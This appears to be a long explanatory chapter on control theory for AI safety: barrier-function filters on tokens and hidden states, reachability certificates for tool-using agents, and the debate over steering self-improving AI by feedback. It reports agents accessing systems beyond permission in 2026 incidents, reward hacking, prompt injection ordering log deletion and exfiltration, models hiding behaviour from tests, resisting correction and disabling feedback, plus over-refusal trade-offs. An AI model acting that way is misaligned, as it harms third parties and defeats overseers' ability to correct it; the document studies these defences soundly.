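h(new text) ≥ (1 − α) h(old text), with α between 0 and 1.

If the current text has h = 0.6, the next text must score at least 0.42 when α = 0.3 and at least 0.12 when α = 0.8. When α = 1, a case Miyaoka and Inoue call a blacklist, the next text only has to score zero or more. If h starts at zero or above, the condition keeps it there.

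At each step the filter checks tokens in order, starting with the most probable. It appends each one to the text, runs the classifier on the result and keeps the token if the condition holds. It stops once it has kept 30, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the probabilities of the 30 so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from them. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that removing the failing tokens and rescaling the others is the smallest change that makes every drawn token satisfy the condition. They measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Removing and rescaling tokens is the counterpart of the quadratic program that changes a driver's command as little as possible.

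As with the car, the proof holds only if at least one action is permitted at every step. The method does not guarantee that 30 tokens, or even one, will pass the filter.

The 2024 experiment used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta (parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network). Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 samples, each continuing the prompt "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" by up to 30 tokens. The blacklist rejected about 210 tokens per sample, the filter with α = 0.8 about 138, and the filter with α = 0.3 about 162. Both filters rejected fewer tokens than the blacklist even though their conditions are stricter, probably because the blacklist lets the text drift to the edge of the safe set, where many continuations would cross it, while a barrier filter slows the approach, like the one that begins braking 60 m from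 the wall. The experiment used only one prompt, so it's hard to say how general this result is.

Miyaoka and Inoue report that all the filtered texts were positive, but one of the blacklist's continuations includes "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The filter had checked that text after every token, so the classifier must have scored it as positive each time. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that it is hard to build a function that perfectly separates desirable from undesirable texts. They add that the classifier was trained on complete texts, so its scores may be unreliable for fragments such as "It is a".

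### Steering the hidden state

A filter can also act inside the network. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier function to the hidden state, the list of numbers that one of the network's middle layers computes for each token. Here z denotes this list, with zₜ for the current token and zₜ₋₁ for the previous one.

They first collect responses to harmful prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. They then label every token in an unsafe response "unsafe", including harmless opening words, because the response's label doesn't show where the unsafe content begins. Finally, they train a small network b to output non-negative values for hidden states from safe responses and negative values for those from unsafe ones.

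While the model is writing, the method computes b(zₜ) for each token and intervenes if the result is negative. It treats v = zₜ − zₜ₋₁ as the movement that the model proposes and looks for the movement u closest to v that satisfies

∇b · u ≥ −αb(zₜ).

For one barrier function the answer is a formula, so no search is needed:

u = v + λ∇b, where λ = max{0, −(αb(zₜ) + ∇b · v)/|∇b|²}.

The program replaces zₜ with zₜ₋₁ + u, and the network then chooses the next token. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. SaP, an earlier method that allows only flat boundaries and searches for each correction, takes 191 milliseconds.

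Tran and colleagues tested the method, BarrierSteer, on four open models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful response.

| Model | Nine known attacks: no filter | Nine known attacks: BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no filter | Adaptive attack: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
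| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The tests used harmful behaviours absent from the training data, but the nine known attacks were the same methods that had supplied that data. The adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the specific model and defence being tested, was not one of those methods. It still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, where the result also varied widely between training runs.

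With BarrierSteer, the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose by at most four percentage points. Tran and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities, and most of their results support this, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 per cent. With stronger steering (α = 1 instead of 0.01), the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen less than 3 per cent of the time, but the model refused 77 per cent of harmless requests and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 per cent.

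Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 risk categories and combined them with a smooth version of the minimum, which is non-negative only if every barrier is. On Qwen, the combined barrier reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8 to 0.9 per cent, while single barriers reduced it to 4.7 per cent on average.

They also prove that the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition. In this model of the network, the program can push z in any direction and by any amount, so nothing corresponds to momentum or weak brakes. The proof treats b as linear between one token and the next, although b is curved and z jumps by a finite amount each time. It also guarantees little for a state that is already outside the safe set. With α = 0.01, the condition requires the violation to shrink by only 1 per cent per token, and halving it at that rate would take about 69 tokens.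 The measured reductions are better evidence for the method than the proof.

A barrier function on hidden states still checks only the present token. In 2025, Karnik and Bansal proposed using reachability analysis to learn a safety value function on hidden states instead. Their monitor estimates the worst margin that the rest of the text will reach, so it can raise an alarm some tokens before the harmful words appear. A filter then changes the hidden state as little as possible. The estimate extends only to the end of the text.

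### Is a safe score a safe text?

For the car, h was the spare distance to a wall, so proving that h stays non-negative proved that the car doesn't crash. In these text filters, h or b is the output of a trained network, so proving that it stays non-negative shows that the text is safe only if the network judges safety correctly.

A buffer can make up for sensor error if the maximum error is known, but nobody knows the maximum for a text classifier, whose error on a new kind of text can be as large as its whole output range. An error rate measured on a sample of texts can't replace that maximum, because an attacker looks for the texts that the classifier gets wrong. This probably explains much of the gap between BarrierSteer's results against known attacks and its results against the adaptive one.

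Tran and colleagues counted a response as harmful if a classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for such attacks, rated it harmful. They also list that classifier as a source of training labels. If it misses some kinds of harm, the barrier may learn to miss them too, and the results will not show the error. Tran and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where the learned barrier captures the intended property, and they make no worst-case claim about the text.

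Whether a text is safe to send depends partly on the reader's situation, so even a perfect classifier of texts could not determine it from the text alone. For example, "Put it in a bowl" can be harmless or dangerous depending on which bowls are in the kitchen and what the child already knows.

### A filter trained on consequences

Pandya and colleagues therefore define failure by outcomes. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. It takes a written description of the situation and gives each possible action a safety value, which it learns with the discounted Bellman equation. In the main test, the margin ℓ is a car's distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track. In a shopping test, it is the user's budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The wording of an action affects the margin only through the action's outcome.

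In the driving test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 12 m. Every half second, the language model chooses left, right or straight on. The car has no brakes and must pass two round obstacles and reach the end of the track. The table shows how often each policy succeeded when it steered the car for the whole run.

| Policy | Reached the goal (%) | Hit something or left the track (%) |
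|---|---|---|
| Learned filter that sees the true state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| Language model trained to copy that filter | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Language model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the filter that sees the true state, although it has to extract positions and angles from text. Learning to do this takes 66 hours on one graphics card instead of one hour. The two GPT models are from 2024 and 2025 and had no training for this task, so they are a weak guide to what current models could do. The two language models that learned from judgements of single actions make a more informative comparison. The policy reached the goal in 82 per cent of runs with the model trained on correct judgements, and in 44 per cent with the one trained on another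 language model's judgements. A learner can apparently do without its own forecasts if it copies the judgements of something that makes them.

ReGuard is better at steering than at recognizing when it should take over. Pandya and colleagues report that it identified 56 per cent of unsafe actions. They counted a proposed action as unsafe if ReGuard's recovery policy failed when it took control after that action. A better driver might have avoided a crash after some of these actions, so the figure doesn't mean that ReGuard misses 44 per cent of the actions that make a crash unavoidable.

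A filter should be judged by whether its monitor correctly predicts when its own fallback policy will succeed, as the theorem of Bajcsy and Fisac requires. ReGuard's monitor would have allowed 44 per cent of the actions from which ReGuard's own policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that the learned value is close to that of the filter with access to the true state, so it overestimates what ReGuard's weaker recovery policy can achieve. ReGuard rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which the best policy could have recovered. GPT-5 rejected 92 per cent of unsafe actions, but also 98 per cent of safe ones.

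### Why looking one step ahead is too late

Most guardrails for language models classify a proposed output and block it if it looks unsafe. To compare ReGuard with this approach, Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail modelled on Meta's Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would lead directly to a collision. They then used it and ReGuard to supervise three language models steering the car.

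The one-step guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it rejected an action. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would keep moving if the software stopped steering. Cars with this guardrail reached the goal no more often than cars without one, while ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

Pandya and colleagues paired the one-step guardrail with the recovery policy that had reached the goal in 82 per cent of runs on its own, but the success rate barely improved because the guardrail intervened too late. In the test, a car heading straight for the edge of the track needs 12 m to turn away. It travels only 5 m per step, so a one-step monitor raises no alarm until the edge is less than 5 m ahead. Failure becomes inevitable 7 m before that point, so the recovery policy cannot prevent it.

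A shopping agent can get into the same position. In the second test, the cart holds up to ten items, the budget is $50, and the agent may remove at most five items before checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first can reach a point where its remaining removals can't bring the total below $50, even though each earlier removal looked like progress. ReGuard kept seven of eight starting carts within the budget, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model kept five. A difference of two carts is too small to conclude much from, and GPT-4o's result suggests that a general model may not need special training for such an everyday task.

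In a third test, the AI could only give advice to a driver played by another language model. One version of this driver was stubborn and did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard's interventions reduced failures from 55 to 25 per cent for the ordinary driver and from 68 to 57 per cent for the stubborn one. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct manoeuvre, so it only learned how to phrase the advice. For the stubborn driver, it stressed the danger and put the instruction in capitals. This example illustrates Bajcsy and Fisac's earlier warning that methods for anticipating users' reactions could also be used to manipulate them.

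All of this training took place in simulators, where the agent could crash repeatedly without doing harm. Pandya and colleagues name this as a limitation, since many tasks people give agents have no simulator that can reliably identify which actions end in harm. They also offer no formal guarantee.

### A certificate built from an agent's logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace the simulator with records of what an agent has done in normal use. They want a filter that limits the probability of irreversible harm during a task and remains valid when the developer changes the language model.

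Baheri and Wei describe the agent's situation by a short list of predicates, statements that are either true or false, such as "the agent has permission to write files". Each combination of true and false values is one state, so four predicates give at most sixteen states. The inputs are types of tool call. The unsafe states are absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves them, because a deleted database, for example, stays deleted. The call HALT ends the task and hands control to a person, and Baheri and Wei assume that this is always possible and always safe. They also assume that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the call, not on the earlier history or on which model made the call.

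Let H(s, j) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within j more calls. If the probabilities p(s′) of each next state s′ were known, one could compute H backwards from the end of the task:

H(s, j) = max over permitted calls of Σ p(s′) H(s′, j − 1).

H is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. When no calls are left, it is 0 in every other state. Taking the maximum assumes that the language model always picks the most dangerous permitted call. The only protection is the list of permitted calls, so the result holds for any model behind the filter.

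The probabilities have to come from the logs, which give only estimates. Baheri and Wei surround each estimate with a confidence set that contains every distribution within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where

β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here n is the number of observations the estimate uses, k is the number of possible results of the call, R is the number of state-call pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets is wrong. The designer must fix n before looking at the logs, because choosing it afterwards could favour a sample that happens to look safe.

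For example, suppose a call has two possible results, one harmful, there are 100 pairs, and δ is 5 per cent. If the harmful result never occurred in 10,000 observations, its probability may still be as high as 2 per cent. With 100 observations the limit is 20 per cent, and with none it is 100 per cent. The robust version of the calculation uses the most harmful distribution in each set. If the resulting bound exceeds the risk the designer accepts, an algorithm forbids one call in one state and recomputes the bound, repeating this until the bound is acceptable. The algorithm always succeeds, because a filter that permits only HALT has a risk of zero.

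Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. The certified upper bound on risk was 7.2 per cent, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They then repeated the procedure with 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified bound every time. However, the filter was cautious and blocked about half of all moves.

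The more revealing test used a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It could do harm by giving itself access to the directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did any of this, so they contained no examples of harm.

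A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gave unseen dangers a probability of zero. It therefore certified the system as perfectly safe and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent did harm in every run. The robust filter assumed that a call the logs didn't cover could produce any of its possible results. It forbade only 4 per cent of the state-call pairs, and the adversarial agent could do no harm. A simpler rule that forbade every pair with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it forbade 80 per cent of the pairs.

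Baheri and Wei then tested the same filter, unchanged, on real language models. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, each at two randomness settings, plus the scripted agent. Each of these seven controllers ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. When the filter blocked a call, the program requested another from the model, and it halted the task after four blocked calls in a row. The table gives percentages for the scripted agent and for the models at their less random setting.

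| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7 | 0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm. For a single controller, 150 runs without harm are still consistent with a true rate of up to 2 per cent. The largest model did harm only when the hidden instruction misled it, which happened in 31 of the 39 attacks, and the filter stopped all of these by blocking the deletion. The middle model became more useful with the filter, because it tended to give itself access before asking for confirmation, and after a refusal it went back and asked. All three models are small by current standards, but the argument for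 the filter doesn't depend on the model being weak.

### What the engineers had to supply

The filter accounted for a danger that was missing from the logs because engineers had to list every result that each call could have in each state. The robust calculation uses the worst result on that list, so it can guard against something that has never happened, but not against something that nobody listed. Baheri and Wei state that adding impossible results only makes the filter more cautious, while leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. For example, an agent might be allowed to write files in an unprotected directory where another program runs any script it finds. If the list for "write" doesn't include the deletion of a database by such a script, the certificate doesn't cover it. A more capable model might be more likely to discover that it can delete the database this way.

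The predicates also have to record everything relevant. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for signs that the next state depends on history the predicates leave out. When they deliberately removed the predicate for confirmation, the test detected the omission in four of the seven state-call pairs it could check. They warn that the test can show only that a list of predicates is inadequate, never that it is adequate. They also prove that if history can shift the probabilities by a total of up to η, the risk bound over T calls rises by at most Tη/2, which makes the result less useful for long tasks. In the file system the estimated η was 0.08, which would raise the bound by up to 40 percentage points over ten calls, although chance alone would produce an estimate of that size.

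Finally, the engineers had to define harm and provide a safe way to stop. Halting is a reasonable fallback for an agent that edits files, as doing nothing was for Lamport's buffer, but it would be useless for the car in the ReGuard test. The definition of harm covered unauthorized writing, deleting and sending, but none of the predicates recorded what the agent wrote. An agent that waited for confirmation and then filled the protected file with errors would have counted as safe.

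## The case for steering advanced AI by feedback without full understanding

The certificate for the file system worked because engineers could list every possible result of each tool call. Nobody can write such a list for an AI system that helps design its own successors. Some researchers conclude that developers must give such a system exactly the right goals before it begins, since they can't predict what it will become. Others think a roughly good start is enough if developers keep measuring and correcting the system.

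AI researcher Beren Millidge made the case for correction in a February 2025 essay. He asks how an AI system's alignment, the match between its goals and those of the people it is supposed to serve, could survive many rounds of recursive self-improvement. In each round, the system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved version then does the same.

### Correcting the course instead of perfecting the aim

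Millidge imagines engineers who have never thought of feedback and try to reach Mars by pointing a rocket in precisely the right direction and letting it coast. Turbulence and small variations in thrust push it slightly off course. On a straight flight of 200 million km, an error of a hundredth of a degree becomes a miss of about 35,000 km, five times the diameter of Mars. Scientists in that world could correctly argue that nobody can aim so well, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody can get to Mars, because real spacecraft measure their position on the way and fire thrusters to correct their course.

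Millidge thinks much pessimism about alignment has the same form. Pessimists argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, that developers have to give the AI one of these before self-improvement begins, and that self-improvement then disturbs the goals unpredictably. Millidge agrees that a plan relying on a perfect start would almost certainly fail, but he denies that developers need such a plan.

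A feedback controller responds to a deviation whatever its cause, so the designer needn't have foreseen that cause. Feedback also makes the starting point less critical. Millidge suggests that developers need only start somewhere in the region from which correction works, and that models such as Anthropic's Claude may already be in it. He grants that some initial errors cause disaster before any correction can take effect, as when a rocket launches pointing straight down.

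Controllers can also be much simpler than the systems they control. His main example is the PID controller, which adds terms proportional to the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. Such a controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, and a thermostat is simpler still. More speculatively, he points to hunger and thirst as simple signals that govern the behaviour of complicated animals fairly well. If this pattern holds for AI, fairly simple overseers might control systems more intelligent than themselves.

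The last step is that small deviations from a good state behave almost linearly, so standard methods work without a full account of the dynamics. By keeping the system close to the good state, the controller also keeps it easy to control. He writes that a system that starts in a sensible place can therefore remain in one "almost by induction".

The rocket is good evidence that feedback can replace perfect aim, but weaker evidence that a controller needs little knowledge. Navigators know the laws of orbital motion well and use them to compute each correction. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software reported the impulse from small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, and the navigation team read the figures as newton-seconds. The team corrected the course several times, but its model of the thrusters was wrong, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170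 km too low.

Unlike a house with a thermostat, an advanced AI might also try to deceive its controller. People sometimes trick their own appetites, for instance by satisfying a taste for sugar with artificial sweeteners, and Millidge acknowledges that biological controllers such as hunger aren't foolproof. His argument works best for a system that drifts without working against its controller.

### A driver who does not know the destination

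Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the control-theory view in 2019 with a self-driving car going from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Someone who could predict the weather, the other traffic and the friction of every stretch of road could in principle compute all the steering in advance. In practice, small errors would accumulate, and even powerful AI would probably never be able to plan the drive this way. With sensors, the car only has to detect and correct its errors as it drives.

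For Shah, the disturbances are changes in what people want as new technology changes their lives, and the feedback is new information about what they want. He concludes that any alignment proposal should have some way of taking in this information under radically different circumstances, though this need not involve a person checking the AI every few moments.

He also cites theorems which guarantee that a feedback controller will reach its goal safely even if an adversary pushes against it. He explicitly says that the adversary's force must be bounded, so the wind can't be arbitrarily strong. Safety guarantees require this assumption when control input is limited.

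Shah concedes an important difference between driving and alignment. The driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people don't fully know what they want from advanced AI. They can't always give adequate feedback, and somebody has to look after the process by which they work out what they want. If an AI persuades its users to want whatever it already provides, their feedback will show no error, however far the system has moved from what they would otherwise have wanted.

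This concession probably weakens the case for a set point more than the case for a forbidden set. A driver who can't decide between two cities still knows she doesn't want to hit a wall. Likewise, people who disagree about the ideal future could agree that an AI shouldn't disable its own monitoring, but they would have to specify that rule well enough for a controller to apply it.

Shah is fairly optimistic even about the case where the questions become too difficult for people to answer. He argues that by the time an AI needs help only with questions beyond human understanding, it has probably learned the simpler parts of what people want, including that they don't want to die out. Better AI tools could also help people understand the difficult questions. Both arguments depend on the AI still trying to learn from people's answers.

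### What the controller would need

For Millidge's proposal to work, developers would need sensors that detect misalignment along most of the dimensions in which it can occur. The sensors he lists are tests of behaviour, deliberate attempts to provoke bad conduct, and interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean. Developers have an advantage over engineers of physical machines because they can read every number in the network, but Millidge expects that making full use of this will require significant advances in interpretability.

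They would also need actuators, the means by which a controller acts on a system. For a neural network, these include further training, edits to its parameters and changes to its internal activity while it runs. Together, the actuators must cover the directions the system can drift in, and each must push the right way. Millidge says that if turning up a "go left" dial makes the vehicle go right, the controller is doomed from the start. The strength of the push can vary in complicated ways as long as its direction is reliable.

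The controller also needs a target and a measure of distance from it, both precise enough for a computer to use. The delay between a deviation and the response has to be short, since a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Millidge's main remedy for delay is to pause the AI after each round of self-improvement until testing and correction are complete. He thinks people could take part in every round if each one consists of retraining a model over weeks or months.

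Several readers agreed that developers should do all this but doubted that the essay made it easier. One said researchers had been calling for this for over 15 years. The essay's main contribution is a different standard of success, under which developers have to show that they can keep the system in an acceptable region throughout the process, rather than reach one exact point before it begins. This may be easier, but it still requires an argument about every round.

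### The induction step

A proof by induction would show that the system starts in a set S of acceptable states, and that if it is in S after one round, it is still in S after the next. A set with the second property is an invariant set, like the one in Lamport's proof for the buffer.

Millidge gives a reason to expect the step to hold but doesn't prove it. His reasoning is circular. The controller keeps the system near the good state because the linear approximation works there, and the approximation works because the system stays near that state. Engineers can make such an argument sound by showing that no single disturbance is large enough to push the system out of the region where the approximation holds. Asymptotic stability alone doesn't establish this, because its definition describes a system that starts slightly away from the good state and is not disturbed again, whereas self-improvement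 would disturb the system in every round.

The word "almost" also matters over many rounds. If each round independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the system in S, the chance that it stays there for all 100 rounds is only about 37 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each round, the total chance of leaving S is at most 10 per cent, however many rounds follow. An AI that helps to make its successors better aligned might produce such a decline, but nobody has measured one.

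### Drift, correction and delay

Suppose one number, e, measures how far a system's goals have moved from where its developers want them. In each round the existing deviation grows by a tenth, because each version passes on its faults in slightly exaggerated form. The round also adds new drift of at most w, and retraining can remove at most c. In the worst case, with retraining at full strength,

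new e = 1.1e + w − c.

(If this is negative, the developers stop correcting at zero.) The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to test the induction step.

Let w = 1 and c = 2. A deviation of 10 grows by 1 and gains another 1 from drift, so retraining at full strength, which removes 2, just holds it at 10. The states from 0 to 10 form an invariant set. If the drift stays at its worst, a system that starts at 11 reaches 11.1 after one round and moves further away in every later round. In general, the edge of the invariant set lies at (c − w)/0.1. If w is greater than c, no such set exists.

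Now suppose that the system starts at zero but the developers don't notice the drift for k rounds. The deviation reaches 10w(1.1ᵏ − 1) before they begin to correct it. They can still bring it back if

1.1ᵏ < c/w.

With c/w = 2, they have seven rounds. After seven uncorrected rounds, the deviation is 9.5, and removing it takes about 31 more rounds of full-strength correction if the drift continues. After eight, the deviation is 11.4, which is too large.

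Some harm may occur before the system gets that far. The last column of the table assumes that e must never exceed 5.

| Worst drift per round | Largest deviation that correction can contain | Longest delay from which the system can return | Longest delay if e must stay at or below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 14 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 1 | 10 | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3 rounds | 3 rounds |
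| 2 | 0 | none | none |

If the drift is 1 and correction begins after six rounds, the system would eventually return to its target, but e would already have passed 5. A developer who checked only the final state would count this as a success.

Old measurements can also cause overcorrection. Suppose a model has a deviation of +1, meaning that it complies with slightly too many harmful requests. A negative deviation means that it refuses too many harmless ones. In each round, the developers subtract the full deviation they measured two rounds earlier, and nothing else changes the model's behavior. The deviation goes from +1 through 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4, and the swings keep growing. If the developers subtract only half the measured deviation, the swings die out, but they also correct new drift less strongly.

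Pausing after each round would help a great deal. If the developers could always bring e back to zero before the next round, correction would no longer have to keep pace with drift, and even a small c would be enough. They would still need to know that a single round can't carry the system past the point where correction works, and they would lose time. Millidge considers a halt to AI progress as a whole very unlikely because of the money invested in it, and the same financial pressure would make it expensive for one developer to stop after every round.

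Developers could instead save time by letting AI systems do the checking and correcting. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* warns against a version of this in which an AI improves itself from the results of its actions, because people lose the chance to apply their own judgement that they have when the AI needs them to improve it. The essay therefore proposes limits on self-modification without a person in the loop, but concedes that the line is hard to draw, since two systems that each lack feedback can form a loop together. An automated check would shorten the delay in the example, but it would also remove people as an independent sensor.

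### Two delays in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to discover unwanted behaviour. In both, agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. People had to notice and correct the behaviour in each case, although neither involved recursive self-improvement.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ended on 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in a separate investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

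The delay was longer than that week, because OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents communicating through an improvised channel, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. Another team had noticed the channel and unauthorized internet access about a month before that. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Part of the delay therefore came after detection, while people were deciding what the signals meant.

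The other incident took much longer to come to light. An agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 19 June, local time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows from documents tabled in parliament that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the agency's staff checked the inbox only once a day. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

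How serious a 54-day delay before discovery is depends on how long one round of the worked example takes. If a round took a month, fewer than two would pass, which every row of the table except the last allows. If a round took a day, 54 would pass, far too many for any row. We can't tell from the incidents which speed is realistic, because they provide no evidence of how quickly a self-improving system would change.

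In both cases people found the problem and acted on it, which is evidence that feedback can work when the harm is recoverable. OpenAI found no sign that the agent in Australia had reached patient records. If it had copied them, no later correction could have made them private again. The incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude undiscovered intrusions.

### Knowing too little about the dynamics

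One reader objected that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, and that nobody can draw a realistic path to good values the way rocket engineers can draw one to Mars and steer back to it. In the reader's view, Millidge's list of things to develop amounts to saying that we should learn the physics, which is the difficult part.

The best reply is that a controller requires only partial knowledge of the system's dynamics. In the worked example, developers would need to know a bound on the drift, how strongly retraining changes behaviour and whether the change is in the right direction, but not how the network represents its goals. Millidge proposes studying these properties first in weaker systems and toy models. For instance, researchers could put a small model through twenty rounds of self-training and record how far its behaviour moves in each. Applying the result to a much more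 capable model would require an assumption linking the two, as it did for the car whose brakes were tested at low speed.

Feedback can even push a system in the wrong direction. According to Axios, OpenAI found that in some training runs its agents received rewards after reaching their goals by unintended methods, and it acknowledged that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. In one run, the agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed. In Millidge's terms, the dial was turned left and the system went right. Finding the error made it possible to change the training, but a controller that relied on the dial in the meantime would have made the behaviour worse.

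Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) also argues that alignment researchers should use control theory. Millidge likes control theory because controllers can do without detailed models, whereas Perrier likes it because it makes researchers state their models, the possible disturbances and what they can measure. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, and asks for a description of the state and the available controls at each. For the layers that govern learning and behaviour, he expects only partial measurements and recommends methods that limit the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. His position paper doesn't show that anyone can build such models for a frontier system, but it does show that control theory includes much more than simple controllers.

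### Measuring the wrong thing

Another reader argued that the missing sensor undermines the whole proposal. Researchers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If they had a good measure, they could adjust the model's parameters until the model satisfied it, and wouldn't need control theory. An imperfect measure would tend to become less reliable once they optimized for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

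Even with a good measure, developers would still need control theory. Each round of learning can introduce new errors and each adjustment can have side effects, so developers would have to decide how often to measure and how strongly to correct. The measure does not have to be perfect, but as with text classifiers, nobody knows how large a buffer its errors would require.

Feedback can't correct drift that the tests don't detect. Suppose a system drifts in two independent ways, by 1 per round in each, and the tests detect only one. The developers remove the detected drift every round, so every report shows zero drift. After ten rounds the undetected drift is at least 10, and correcting the detected drift more accurately would not reduce it.

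One participant in a related debate said that training probably moves a network along comparatively few of the directions in which its billions of parameters could in principle drift. If so, developers could manage with far fewer sensors than they would need to cover every direction, which seems hopeless, but they would have to find out which directions matter.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes how correction can stop while problems remain, which Gillen calls the feedback loop running out of fuel. In the example, a shipbuilder tests a new kind of cargo ship on a lake and repairs every leak, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once it passes all the lake tests, they provide no more errors to correct, and most of the remaining work is estimating how the ocean differs from the lake.

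He thinks machine learning makes the difficulty worse. Developers can usually remove an unwanted behaviour by training against examples, but they often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. In the second case, the correction changes the sensor's reading but not the system's state.

Gillen accepts that better tests and interpretability improve the chances somewhat, but he still considers the iterative path almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining ways an AI could pass every test and later go wrong. He admits that this can mislead in either direction, because someone looking for flaws will find implausible ones and miss plausible ones. The ship example is a convincing argument that testing alone isn't enough, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is.

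### Jumps and thresholds

Control theory often deals with quantities that change smoothly, but a round of self-improvement makes a finite change. One reader warned that even a small change could have large effects, and expected capability thresholds to make past trends misleading.

Control theory can handle sudden changes, as the car on squares showed, but it can guarantee safety only if there is a limit on where a jump can lead. Developers can often make each change smaller by training less per round and testing more often.

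Smaller rounds of training may not make the change at a threshold any smaller. A model that cannot tell when somebody is testing it has no way to treat tests differently from ordinary use. A small amount of training might be enough for it to learn to recognize tests, and it could then behave well only in them. Developers can watch for that ability and trust their other tests less once it appears, but only if they thought of the threshold in advance.

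Gillen considers a proposal to take an AI through all such changes slowly, looking for problems and training them away throughout. He doubts that this would help much, because a superhuman AI researcher could pass obedience tests it knew about. Going slowly shortens the delay in correcting a problem only if the system can't hide it.

### When the system stops accepting correction

Millidge wants to start with a corrigible model, one that accepts correction and preferably helps with it. He argues that a well-aligned AI would want to stay well aligned, so it should support the controller or at least not oppose it.

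One reader, who didn't share the pessimists' fear, thought this missed their main point. Pessimists fear that an early AI already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. As it becomes more capable, they fear, it will recognize that it could pursue those goals better without human interference. They don't necessarily claim that small deviations grow from round to round. In the worked example, their fear would correspond to a large deviation at the start, a sensor that reads zero, and a c that drops to zero at some level of capability.

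Shah describes how such resistance could arise even in a system designed to learn from people. Suppose an AI estimates what people want and always chooses the action that scores best by its current estimate. New feedback might change the estimate and lead the AI to take actions that score badly by the current one. Disabling the feedback can therefore be a good plan by the current estimate.

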